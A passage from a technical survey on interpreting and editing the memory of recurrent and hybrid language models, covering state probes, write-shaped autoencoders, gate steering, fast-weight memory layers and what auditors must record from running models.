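Suppressing heads chosen by a probe can break a task even if other heads matter as much. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, also by Jiang (2026), used a probe to find heads in Mamba-2 whose gates respond strongly to boundary tokens such as line breaks. Suppressing the output of these heads reduced retrieval of a hidden fact from 30 out of 30 trials to none. But suppressing a second set of heads, which barely overlapped with the first, affected the model's predictions at least as much.

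Replacing an entire state avoids having to choose directions. Zeng and colleagues redirected the hybrid's answers by copying one group's recurrent states, but copying the states of either of two other groups had no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the first group's states, although replacing whole states doesn't show which numbers in them identify the question.

### Larger models

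Wang and Reid tested no purely recurrent model above 2.8 billion parameters. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, studied two Mamba-2 models with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters. Each prompt named a person, then listed people and their professions. The researchers trained probes on the flattened states after that person's entry to identify which of 20 professions the person had. The probes were more accurate, and worked from earlier layers, when a word in the text marked the entry as the target. In a matching task with phone numbers, marking the target more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists.

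To test whether the model uses the information in its state, Yarden and colleagues patched the gates that control how strongly each layer writes to that state. Replacing the gate values at only the ten or so tokens of the target phone number raised accuracy on the unmarked list nearly to the level of the marked one. Turning the same gates up made accuracy almost perfect, and turning them down severely reduced it. What the model writes to its state therefore affects its answer in larger models too. But the probe only had to choose among 20 labeled professions, which is easier than ranking the whole vocabulary as the Jacobian lens does, so its results don't show that the lens would work as well at this size.

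### The unread cache in a hybrid

Wang and Reid read Nemotron's residual stream and the states of 23 Mamba-2 layers, but not its attention cache. Such a reading could miss much of the in-context information. Afendulev and colleagues tested two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, on looking up items in a dictionary or list. The models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy with only the cache, and none of it with only the recurrent states.

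The result was the opposite for instructions about how to reply. After reading an instruction to answer only in French, a model with only its recurrent states usually did so, while one with only its cache almost never did. The model with only its cache could still name French when asked which language it was supposed to use.

Deleting one store creates a condition that was absent from the model's training, which could cause some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent states from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the value from the first text, written in the language specified by the second.

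A lens on a hybrid's recurrent states might therefore show the language of the coming reply and the general topic but miss the particular facts that the model could look up. This could explain why so few list words were readable from Nemotron's state. But Afendulev and colleagues did not test Nemotron, and confirming this explanation would require reading its cache.

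## Tracing and editing what is written to the recurrent state

The Jacobian lens reads a whole recurrent state at once. Researchers have also tried to break a state into the individual writes that built it and test what each write does. Ideally, they could find the write that stored Ana's code and remove or replace it without changing Ben's.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream can't supply a replacement for a write, because its components are single vectors with no separate key and value. A write in a Gated DeltaNet layer is the outer product of a key and a value, typically a 128 by 128 matrix, and the key determines which later queries will retrieve the value.

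A researcher could instead flatten the state into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary autoencoder on it. Each component would have the right size but would not have to be an outer product, so it could mix many writes with different keys.

### Components shaped like a write

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained an autoencoder whose components are themselves outer products, p sᵀ, where s acts as a key and p as a value. Each component needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384.

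Young ran 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens each through Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model, and saved the recurrent states of layers 1, 9 and 17. The autoencoder approximates each state as a weighted sum of at most 32 of its 2,048 components. It is trained on these accumulated states, not on the separate writes.

In the head Young studied most, in layer 9, only 316 of the 2,048 components were active on new text. Young compared each with the model's own writes at the tokens where it was active. The cosine similarity averaged 0.26 for 222 of them and was close to zero for the other 94. Some components had recognizable triggers, such as punctuation next to the numbers in a list for one, and pieces of names the text had just introduced for another.

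### Replacing one write

To test a component, Young runs the model up to a token where it is the strongest active component, subtracts the model's write from the state, adds the component at the strength the autoencoder gave it, and lets the model continue. One comparison run deletes the write without replacing it, and another inserts a random component at the same strength. The score is the KL divergence between the model's altered and original predictions for the next token, which is zero when they are identical.

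The learned component came closer to the original prediction than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the learned component, 1.09 with deletion and 2.02 with the random component. These positions come from only one head in each of three layers, but the other active heads in layer 9 gave similar results, with the learned component closer at 82.6% to 93.2% of positions.

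Replacements brought the model's predictions closer to the original but didn't always restore them. In a further analysis of layer 9, the model's most likely next word still changed at about 40% of positions after a replacement, compared with 63–70% after a deletion. The size of these effects is also hard to reconcile with another of Young's results. Across 20 passages, deleting every write at which one of the 222 better-aligned components was active made the model's predictions worse by only 0.005 bits per token.

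### How hard it is to beat deletion

Deletion is a weak baseline, because a component can bring the state closer to the original than deletion does even if it captures little of the write. For example, at the best strength, a component with a cosine similarity of 0.26 with the write removes only 0.26², or about 7%, of the squared error that deletion leaves.

Young's way of deleting a write makes the competitor even weaker. Under the gated delta rule, a token first erases what the memory returns for its key, then adds the new value. Young removes only the addition. If a text changes Ana's code from 10 to 30 at full write strength, the memory should go from (10, 0) to (30, 0). Removing the addition leaves (0, 0), while skipping the token would have left (10, 0).

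Similarity to the write doesn't explain the success either. Components with a negative median similarity beat deletion at 91.5% of 481 positions, about as often as the best-aligned ones. Young also tried a simpler substitute, keeping only the strongest outer product from an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction of the flattened state. It beat deletion 91.36% of the time, compared with 91.25% for the specially shaped components at the same positions. Young's explanation is that decay leaves the state dominated by one direction, which both methods find. If so, a component can pass the test by matching that direction without identifying what the current token wrote.

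A stricter test would compare each component with the head's average write, or with the component for a similar fact. If a component represents Ana's code, inserting it should make the model answer 10, and inserting the component for Ben's code should not.

### Predicting the change in a word's score

Young also derives a formula for how a component affects the output. Suppose someone adds p sᵀ to the state with strength a, and the model predicts a word several tokens later. The word's score changes by about

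a · G · (s·q) · (p·e).

G, the product of the forget gates α at the tokens in between, is the share of the addition that survives decay. s·q measures how strongly the later query q reads the component, and p·e measures how much the retrieved vector raises the word's score, where e is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. With a strength of 1, three forget gates of 0.9, s·q = 0.5 and p·e = 2, the score rises by 0.73, which roughly doubles the word's odds.

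The formula ignores the erasing part of the delta rule. Suppose s is Ana's key, (1, 0), and the next token writes under Ben's key, (0.6, 0.8), at full strength. That write removes 36% of what Ana's query would retrieve from the component, even without decay. The formula is a good approximation only if later keys barely overlap with s.

It also simplifies the route to the output. The row e is longer than p, so the layer's output matrix must map between them, and later layers can change the result again. Young includes these effects in G. It is also unclear which vector is multiplied with the query. Young puts the key first in the model's own write but multiplies the state by the query without transposing the state. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the same key-first layout but transposes the state, which would swap the roles of p and s.

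Young reports a median R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, and says that the formula has no fitted parameters. According to the appendix, however, G is estimated by least squares, with a separate value for each combination of prompt, component and word. These fitted values can account for most of the differences the formula is supposed to predict. The fit also held only for the highest-scoring words, and R² fell to about 0.05 for the word ranked 50th.

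In a second, more informative experiment, Young used the formula to choose a direction that should raise a given word's score, wrote it at one position, and measured the change in score over 2,000 trials. The score moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between the predicted and measured sizes of the change was only 0.16. The predicted sizes were slightly less accurate than always guessing the average change (R² = −0.06).

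### Editing the model's output

A single write in this direction rarely changes the text, so Young wrote it at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write. Words the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in the next 20 tokens in 100% of 300 trials, up from 33.3%. Words initially ranked around 17,000th or lower never appeared. Doubling the size of the edit reduced the overall success rate from 25.0% to 16.7%.

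The 300 trials come from 30 prompts, five positions and only two target words, so they amount to fewer than 300 independent tests. Young computed the direction from the model's output matrices, so the result shows that editing the model's writes can steer it, but doesn't test the learned components. Paulo and colleagues had already steered an RWKV model through its state in 2024, although Young believes that the edit in these trials was the first such edit to the memory of a state-space or hybrid recurrent layer.

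Edits with the components themselves had smaller effects. Removing one component at 150 positions where it was active lowered the probability of the word it favored by a median of 11%. That word ranked about 68,000th, so the output was unlikely to change. Adding the component at 150 other positions had no significant effect, even at four times its usual strength.

In Qwen3.5-4B, Young strengthened components that are most active at sentence boundaries. Line breaks fell from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens across 40 prompts, while strengthening random components twice as much raised them to 19.0. Young also applied the method to components from another layer that were supposed to respond to proper nouns, but this did not change how often the model wrote capitalized words. Those components barely distinguished proper nouns from other words.

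### Other models and repeated training

The replacement test gave very different results in other models. For each model, the table shows a similarity score (the median cosine between its better-aligned components and its writes) and how often a component did better than deletion.

| Model and layer | Similarity to the model's writes | Component beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.262 | 91.2% of 1,851 |
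| Qwen3.5-4B, layer 12 | 0.152 | 48% of 600 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, layer 32 | 0.085 | – |
| DeltaNet 1.3B, layer 12 | 0.997 | 48.3% of 395 |
| RWKV-7 1.5B, layer 12 | 0.180 | 45.3% of 6,591 |
| Mamba-2 370M, layer 24 | 0.058 | 88.1% of 2,500 |

In the 4B model, replacement was no better than deletion, even though the autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately than in the small model. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a state well without finding parts that work as writes. This result contradicts a sentence in Young's appendix, according to which components won more than 89% of the time across the whole Qwen range.

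DeltaNet and Mamba-2 show most clearly that similarity does not always predict successful replacement. Young suggests that because DeltaNet has no decay, its components match the average of everything written so far and miss the latest write. For Mamba-2, Young treats the write as diagonal and gives the components a different shape, but Mamba-2's update also adds an outer product. This choice of write and shape may partly explain Mamba-2's low similarity.

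Within the Qwen family, similarity fell as the models grew, from 0.262 to 0.152 and then 0.085. Each figure comes from a single head, so the trend could also reflect the choice of head.

The formula did not transfer to Mamba-2 (R² = −0.07) or the 4B model (R² = −0.05) either. The generation edit had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 attempts to make the model produce chosen words.

Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start gave roughly the same number of components of each kind, but fewer than 1% of the individual components recurred. A label such as "component 53 marks new names" therefore applies only to one training run. If two runs split the same state in different ways and both reconstruct it well, neither set of components can be taken as the definitive list of what the model wrote.

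### From single writes to the whole state

Even a perfect account of each write would not fully explain the state, because a state after 1,000 tokens contains up to 1,000 writes that later tokens have weakened and partly erased. Small errors in the individual replacements could also add up. In a test closer to the full problem, Young substituted the autoencoder's version in all 16 heads of layer 9, and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by 0.76%. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how much perplexity rises when the layer's states are empty, since a hybrid model may predict text well without them.

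*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) decodes an entire accumulated state in a much simpler model. The researchers trained a one-layer linear version of Mamba to read key-value pairs and recall the values. The state looked like random numbers until they multiplied it on one side by the queries for every word in the vocabulary, and on the other by the matrix that turns outputs into word scores. This gave a table with a column for every possible key and a row for every possible value. Its large entries matched the pairs in the text, so a reader could look up "Ana" and find 10.

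This worked because a one-layer model computes its queries directly from the input words, so Koren and colleagues could list every query in advance. In a deep model, the query for "Ana" also depends on the surrounding text. The one-layer model also had no delta rule, so nothing in the text erased earlier pairs.

The table is only approximate because the keys overlap. For a state with N numbers on the key side and D on the value side, Koren and colleagues estimate the chance of correct recall as

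Φ(√(N·D/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V)),

where F is the number of pairs, V is the vocabulary size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term compares the stored value with the interference from other items. The second is roughly the size of the largest of V random errors, which the right answer has to beat. With 16 pairs and 1,024 words, the formula gives about 81% for a 32-by-32 state and more than 99.9% for a 64-by-64 one. Accuracy in their trained linear models followed this curve closely.

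### Tracing a name through Mamba

Another approach starts from a task and looks for the layers and positions that carry the information needed to do it. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used prompts that name three friends, such as Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and then describe Lauren and Isaac giving a necklace to someone. The prompt ends just before the recipient's name, which should be "Lucas". The Mamba model they studied has 370 million parameters and 48 layers, and it completes about 96% of these prompts correctly.

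Researchers first changed one name in the prompt, then patched each layer's input at each token position from the altered run into the original run. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. Next, they blocked every layer from passing task-specific information between tokens and restored layers one at a time until the model reached about 90% accuracy. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of restored layers, while layer 0 was in only 18% of the sets. This suggests that layer 0 works mostly on each token separately and that layer 39 moves the names between tokens.

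Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched parts of the short convolution in layer 39 and found that it shifts each name one position forward, so the recurrent state receives "Lucas" at the token after the name. They don't know what purpose the shift serves in their task. Koren and colleagues found a similar shift in their small model, where it put each key in the same write as the value that followed it. Recall failed completely when they removed the convolution.

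They then tried to change the stored name. For each name and position, they averaged 50 to 100 of the vectors that enter the recurrent part of layer 39. They then subtracted the old name's average and added the new name's. This made the model favor the new name in more than 95% of cases. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those from the fourth and fifth, where a name occurs for the second time, were much less so. The model seems to represent a repeated name differently, which would help it find the name that occurs only once.

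Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that layer 39 stores names linearly, meaning that each name corresponds to a direction that one can add or subtract. But their edits changed the input to the recurrent state, and Mamba forms each write by multiplying two vectors computed from that input. If the write gate stayed fixed, doubling the input would quadruple the write. The experiment is good evidence that names correspond to directions in the input, but linear storage in the state itself is an inference.

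Patching the state directly showed that it carries the relevant information through to the last token, the only position where layer 39 passes on its result. The partial circuit doesn't yet explain what layer 15 contributes or how the layers after 39 turn the result into a name.

### Changing or tracing the gates

A researcher can also change the strength of a write without changing its content. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) does this in Gated DeltaNet layers to make models less likely to give in to a user's pressure or cling to a wrong answer. It multiplies the write gate β by a number between 0 and 1 at some prompt tokens and moves β part of the way toward 1 at others. For example, a gate of 0.5 could fall to 0.1 or rise to 0.75. The edits stop when the model starts to reply, but the altered state still influences the reply.

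The effect of such edits may depend on which heads and tokens they target. Jiang studied the Mamba-2 heads that respond to boundary tokens. Flattening the gates' response to the input left them at a learned default value, so the heads could still write, and prediction error increased by at most 0.16 nats. Silencing the same heads' output increased it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Yarden and colleagues saw large effects on recall when they changed the gates on the tokens that a question asked about.

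*DeltaTrace* traces the difference between two runs back through the gates, keys, values and queries. Suppose a forget gate is 0.8 in one run and 0.9 in the other, while the old state is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. The retained state rises from 8 to 18. Changing the gate first attributes 9 of that increase to the state and 1 to the gate, while changing the state first attributes 8 and 2. *DeltaTrace* averages the two results, giving 8.5 and 1.5, and repeats the calculation for each earlier token. The parts always add up to the full change, but the split between them is a convention, so a researcher would still need a patch to confirm that any one part matters by itself.

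### Subspace bottlenecks

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for places where Mamba passes too much information through too few channels. They measured how widely each layer of the 24-layer Mamba-130M spreads its processing over its parameters, and found that this peaked at layer 20. They divided that layer's activity into 768 parts, which they call subspaces, and found that 668 varied strongly with the gate controlling state updates.

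They then set each of the 668 to zero in turn. Next-word accuracy fell by at least 2% for 435 of them and changed by less than 2% for another 155. The steering method multiplies the first group by 5 and the second by 2, regardless of the text. Sunku Mohan and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. On a test of finding a fact hidden in 1,000 tokens, Mamba-130M improved from 84% to 92%.

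Several of the results are less convincing. The paper reports Mamba's largest gain on instruction following, but its comparison of steering targets lists 72.5% accuracy on that benchmark both with and without steering. Steering other layers or random subspaces lowered the score, so the choice of target mattered there only for avoiding damage. The researchers cut the inputs of one long-text benchmark to 256 tokens, and the unmodified model already scored 100% accuracy on it.

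The 590 amplified subspaces make up 77% of the layer, a large share for a bottleneck. Sunku Mohan and colleagues also retrained a redesigned model that did better on long-text tests, but they changed several parts of it at once, so the gain can't be attributed to relieving the bottleneck at layer 20. Even if the steering works as reported, it strengthens most of the layer's activity, so it can't single out one stored fact, such as Ana's code.

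## Models that train some of their weights while reading

The recurrent layers described so far keep their memory in a matrix or a vector. Some newer layers keep it in the weights of a small neural network, which they train on the incoming text by gradient descent. This method moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces an error. A model with such a layer has slow weights, which are the same for every text, and other weights that depend on what it has read.

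### Test-time training layers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, call their version a test-time training layer. Like an attention layer, it multiplies each token's vector by slow matrices to produce a key k, a value v and a query q. A small network f with weights W then tries to predict the value from the key, and the layer takes a gradient step to reduce the squared error

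ℓ(W) = ‖f(k; W) − v‖².

The layer reads the memory by passing the query q through the network, and it outputs the result, f(q; W). Ordinary training sets the slow matrices so that memorizing these pairs helps the model predict the next word.

The simpler version of f is a single matrix with a normalization step, while the other has two layers, with a hidden layer four times as wide as the input. For every text, f starts with the same weights W₀, which ordinary training also sets, so restoring W₀ resets the memory.

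Sun and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. On long books, Mamba's predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens of context, while those of models using either version of the new layer kept improving up to 32,000. The two-layer version was slow in practice. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) uses the same kind of layer.

### The delta rule as one training step

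The delta rule, a gradient step on ½‖Wk − v‖², is the simplest case, in which f is a plain matrix. The gradient is (Wk − v)kᵀ, so a step of size β changes the memory to

W − β(Wk − v)kᵀ = W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ.

Sun and colleagues show that linear attention is also a special case, in which W starts at zero and the layer computes every gradient at that starting point. Because Ana's and Ben's keys overlap, the result depends on when the layer computes Ben's gradient. Computing it before storing Ana's code gives (22, 16), as the additive rule does, and computing it afterwards gives (18.4, 11.2), as the delta rule does.

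Test-time training layers fall between the two because, for speed, they compute gradients for 16 tokens at a time. Two facts in the same group interfere as they would in linear attention, and the correction applies only between facts in different groups. In a model with 125 million parameters, going from one group of 2,048 tokens to groups of 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, more than any other change Sun and colleagues tried.

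### Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines attention over recent tokens with a deeper network that serves as long-term memory. The network learns to associate keys with values, and the paper calls the gradient of its loss "surprise". If the memory already returns 10 for Ana's code, reading that code again produces little or no gradient, but reading that it is now 30 produces a large one.

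After a surprising passage the gradient can become very small, and the memory may then miss what follows. Behrouz and colleagues therefore add momentum, which carries part of each change over to the next token:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t

M stands for the memory's weights, S for the current change, and ∇ℓ for the gradient. The layer computes η and θ from its input. It also shrinks old weights over time, which these equations leave out.

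Momentum makes individual writes harder to trace. Suppose η is 0.5, a token changes one weight by 8, and later tokens produce no gradient. The weight then changes by another 4, 2, 1 and so on, for a total of 16. A snapshot taken right after the token would therefore contain only half of the write. An engineer would have to copy S as well as M to pass the resumption test.

Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans can handle more than 2 million tokens and find hidden facts more accurately than the models they compared it with. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, notes that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce.

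### Fast-weight Product Key Memory

A larger memory network can store more but needs more computation per token, because every read and write uses all of its weights. Zhao and Jones avoid this with a table of 262,144 slots, each holding a value vector, and use only eight slots per token. The layer splits a query in half and compares each half with its own set of 512 "sub-keys". Each slot corresponds to a pair of sub-keys, one from each set, and its score is the sum of their scores. The layer can therefore find the highest-scoring of the 512 × 512 slots with 1,024 comparisons.

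Each read outputs a weighted average of the eight values. The layer trains this average to match the value vector of the next token, so that a later query like "Ana's code is" retrieves what came next. A gate sets the weight of each token's error and also controls how much the model relies on the memory.

| Layer | What it predicts | Loss | What changes | How old content disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
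| Test-time training | A token's value from its key | Squared error | All weights of the small network | Each text starts again from W₀ |
| Titans | The value associated with a key | An associative-memory loss | All weights of the memory network, plus the momentum | Decay shrinks old weights |
| Fast-weight Product Key Memory | The next token's value from the current query | Half the squared error, times the gate; a second loss evens out slot use | Values in the slots it read, and the sub-keys | Later writes replace it |

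During training, the layer updates its slots after every 512 tokens. Sun and colleagues keep separate weights for each text, but Zhao and Jones use one set for all the texts in a batch. In some tests, they also carried the weights over from one 4,096-token segment to the next. If a company served a model this way, one user's text could affect another user's reply.

Adding three of these layers to a model with 112 million parameters brings the total to 519 million. About 403 million of those are slot values, so more than three quarters of the model's parameters can change while it reads.

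### Retrieval and retention

Zhao and Jones hid five codes in long texts and asked models for one of them. Models without full attention often scored below 10% after reading the text once, but above 50% after a second reading and above 70% after further readings. They summarize the accuracy as 70–90%. Zhao and Jones trained the models on 4,096-token texts, and retrieval still worked at 128,000 tokens.

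The update rule suggests one reason rereading helps. If a query gives equal weight to eight slots, each slot receives an eighth of the correction and contributes an eighth of its value to the next read. A single update then removes at most 8 × 1/64, or one eighth, of the error. It removes nearly all of the error only if one slot has nearly all the weight.

The models didn't retain information well over longer periods. Zhao and Jones had them read 4 million tokens from each of six fields in turn, including law, medicine and mathematics, updating only their fast weights. The models got better at predicting text from each field as they read it, but often lost that improvement while reading later ones.

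Models with full attention learned to keep the memory's gate near zero. Models used the memory more when Zhao and Jones limited attention to the last 512 tokens for most of training. A researcher should check the gate before interpreting the slots, because the model may not be using their contents.

### What the slots contain

Zhao and Jones examined what the model retrieved as it answered that the code for ID 8320 was 964876. At each digit, they listed the eight slots retrieved in each of two layers. For each slot, they showed the query token and next token from the latest write, along with the surrounding text.

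Most of the slots contained the right next digit. The first digit was the hardest because the model had to pick out the right ID. Only 7 of the 16 slots had the correct digit and context, and four others came from the codes of different IDs. For the second digit, when the model could use the first digit to find the next one, 13 of the 16 were correct.

This is close to the readable list of entries that a summed matrix can't provide. But a value vector doesn't contain the surrounding text, so the labels must come from a record of the writes, and they show only the latest write to each slot. When the same kind of model read long texts, 83–85% of its slot accesses over 32,000 tokens went to slots it used more than once, so a slot labeled "Ana's code" could still contain part of an earlier fact. A researcher would also have to change the retrieved slots to confirm that the answer depended on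 them.

The gates show which tokens the model uses the memory for. When a model read an article about the company Sakana AI, the gate in its upper memory layer rose mainly at rare names, while the gate in the lower layer stayed high almost everywhere.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Some researchers argue that ordinary transformers also train a small model as they read, even though their own weights stay fixed. They propose this as an explanation for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) shows how a linear attention layer can reproduce a step of gradient descent.

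Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then asks about the input 3. A one-weight model y = wx, starting from w = 0, has the loss

½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²].

Its slope at zero is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10, so a step of size 0.1 gives w = 1, and the model predicts 3. Linear attention with the inputs as keys, the outputs as values and 3 as the query, scaled by 0.1, returns the same answer:

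0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × 30 = 3.

The pattern in the examples gives 6, so one step gets halfway. In the construction, the layer also subtracts its new predictions from the examples' targets, which leaves the pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer then adds 1.5 to the answer, bringing it to 4.5, as a second gradient step would.

The attention layer's weights never change. If the layer runs with a recurrent state, that state holds 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, the learned weight before scaling. If it runs with an attention cache, the cache holds only the pairs, and the learned weight w appears nowhere.

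### An implied change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, extend the idea of an implied update to softmax attention and to any text. They look at a feedforward layer that follows an attention layer. Let a be the attention output for a query token without the context, a′ the output with it, and W the first matrix of the feedforward layer. They define

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

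Multiplying W + ΔW by a gives Wa′, so the changed layer produces the same result without the context as the original layer does with it. ΔW has rank one, meaning it is the outer product of two vectors. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every position in a sequence, again with a rank-one change.

The formula contains a and a′, which both depend on the query token, so the implied change can differ between queries. Suppose a is (1, 0) for a question about Ana and (0.6, 0.8) for one about Ben, and the context should add 10 to the layer's output for Ana and 20 for Ben. The implied change is then (10, 0) for Ana and 20 × (0.6, 0.8) = (12, 16) for Ben. Using Ana's change to answer the question about Ben would add only 6 instead of 20.

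The same text therefore implies a different weight change for each question, and the computer never stores these changes. The formula describes what the model computes, so an engineer looking for stored information would still have to search the attention cache. For linear attention, however, Dherin and colleagues can separate the formula into a part that depends on the query and a sum of outer products of values and keys, and this sum is the recurrent state.

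They also look for a single change that works for many questions. In the example, (10, 17.5) gives the right answer for both people. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression (fitting a linear rule to examples), they calculated one such change from up to 100 queries, and using more queries made it more accurate on new ones. An engineer could store and inspect this matrix, but it is an approximation that the original model doesn't compute or use.

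### Evidence from trained models

The exact match between context and implied weights holds for any weights, even in an untrained network, as Dherin and colleagues point out. It therefore can't show that a model has learned to do gradient descent. They confirmed the match to about six decimal places in a 10-layer transformer, but that only checks the algebra. They also acknowledge that any series of changes can be written as gradient descent on some suitably chosen loss.

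In transformers trained on linear regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from training on the examples, and they reduced the error similarly. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites several other studies of models trained on such problems that also found behavior like gradient descent.

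Evidence from language models is weaker. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. The two responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's predictions in different ways. Shen and colleagues also note that many earlier experiments used models trained specifically to learn from examples in a prompt, unlike language models, and they consider the equivalence an open hypothesis. Their results count against a close match with ordinary fine-tuning, though a model could still be using some other learning procedure.

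### Why a network is harder to decode than a matrix

An analyst can fully determine a 128-by-128 matrix from its outputs for 128 independent queries, because its output for any other query is a weighted sum of those outputs. If a memory network has nonlinear layers, its outputs for earlier queries may not predict its output for a new one.

It is also hard to tell how much each write contributed to an output. For example, a tiny memory that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1, returns 1 for an input of 1. Raising either weight to 2 makes it return 2, but raising both makes it return 4. If one passage raised the first weight and another raised the second, we can't use simple subtraction to work out how much of the 4 came from each. Real memory networks have thousands of such interactions, as well as nonlinear functions between their layers.

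Fast-weight Product Key Memory avoids part of this problem because its output is a weighted sum once the layer has selected its slots and their weights. The selection is nonlinear, however, and updates to the sub-keys can change which slots a query retrieves.

### Comparing weights before and after reading

Researchers can study what fine-tuning did to a model by subtracting its old weights from its new ones. The same approach works for a test-time training layer, since the layer starts each text with the known weights W₀. The difference W_t − W₀ contains only the changes from reading the text.

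Each token's gradient for a matrix in the memory network is an outer product of the matrix's input and an error signal. The change after 16 tokens therefore has rank at most 16, and a singular value decomposition can find the directions involved. After thousands of tokens, the change may involve every direction, so frequent snapshots of the matrix would be much easier to interpret than a single one at the end.

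A researcher could also compare two texts that differ in only one fact. If Ana's code is 30 instead of 10, the delta-rule memory in the earlier example ends at (31.2, 1.6) instead of (18.4, 11.2). The difference, (12.8, −9.6), comes entirely from her code, and doubling the change in the code would double the difference. That might not hold in a nonlinear memory, so the researcher would have to test several codes. The researcher could also add the difference to the memory in another run to test whether the model's answer changes.

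Dherin and colleagues compare weight changes by the angle between them, which can mislead in a nonlinear network. In the two-weight memory, raising the first weight and raising the second have the same effect on the output, but the changes are at right angles. It is safer to also compare how the changes affect the memory's answers.

Dherin and colleagues also cite Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited facts in a language model by making rank-one changes to its weights. The same kind of edit might work on a memory network, but later training steps could alter or undo it.

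### Sparse Delta Memory

*Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) combines a large table of slots with the gated delta rule. At each token, each head updates only 64 slots and reads 64, which may be different ones. The largest model in the paper has about 8 billion parameters and a recurrent state of another 7.96 billion numbers, compared with 2.2 million in the state of a similar Gated DeltaNet model.

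Ordinary training also sets the memory table's initial contents, so it holds knowledge before the model reads anything. Cabannes and colleagues tested this with models of 1.4 billion parameters. The results table gives the models' average accuracy on short tests of knowledge and reasoning and on RULER's long-text tasks.

| Layer | Initial state | Short tests | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | Zero | 37.9% | 20.1% |
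| Gated DeltaNet | Learned | 38.0% | 20.6% |
| Sparse Delta Memory | Zero | 37.3% | 28.0% |
| Sparse Delta Memory | Learned | 38.5% | 31.4% |

Most of the improvement in retrieval came from the larger state. On the short tests, Sparse Delta Memory outperformed Gated DeltaNet only with a learned initial state, though the differences are small. In the larger model, it scored 50.3% on RULER, while full attention scored 61.3%. Full attention's lead was much bigger when the model had to tell many similar keys apart.

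In these models, Zhao and Jones's distinction between weights and states is less clear, because the same numbers start as trained weights and then change as the model reads.

A good first step in inspecting the table is to compare it with its initial contents. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each head has 230,400 slots, and 100 tokens can change at most 6,400 of them, or less than 3%. The difference in a changed slot combines what was written from the text with what was lost from the trained value. For example, if a number starts at 5, decays to 4.5 and then gains 7.5 from a write, it ends at 12. The difference of 7 is the 7.5 from the text minus the 0.5 lost from the trained value.

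A changed slot may not affect the output either. Tan and colleagues point out that the layer chooses slots separately for reading and writing, so it may write to a slot often but rarely read it. A researcher would need to record reads as well as writes.

### What an audit of the released weights can cover

An auditor with only the released weights can study the initial memory and the slow weights that control how it changes, but can't tell what a running copy has read. The same is true of an ordinary transformer, except that it stores what it reads in a cache separate from its weights, so every running copy still has the weights that the auditor examined. If a model updates its own weights and the software doesn't reset them, two copies of the same release can become different models.

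The audit could also find facts in the initial table that a running copy no longer has. Sparse Delta Memory can overwrite slots whose contents came from training as it processes a long text.

Testing the model's behavior solves this problem only if the tests are long enough. A Fast-weight Product Key Memory that updates every 512 tokens and starts fresh for each prompt will not change its slots during a test shorter than that. The auditor would be testing only the released weights, while users might be talking to a model that has rewritten its slots many times.

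## Recording and replaying the state of a running model

To find out what text a running copy of a model has processed, an auditor needs either a record of its state or enough information to recompute it. Suppose a model's reply to someone gave Ana's code as 20, and an auditor investigates why a week later. The server will have reused the memory that held the conversation, so the auditor depends on what the company saved at the time.

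### What to save

By the resumption test, a snapshot must contain everything the model needs to continue the text.

| Part of the model | What to copy |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention layers | Keys and values for all earlier tokens, with their positions |
| Recurrent layers | One matrix per head, plus the normalizing vector if the layer uses one |
| Short convolutions | The last few inputs to each convolution (three if it spans four tokens) |
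| Layers that train while reading | Current weights, any momentum, and any tokens waiting for the next update |
| Sampling | The next token to process, the sampling settings, and the state of the random-number generator |

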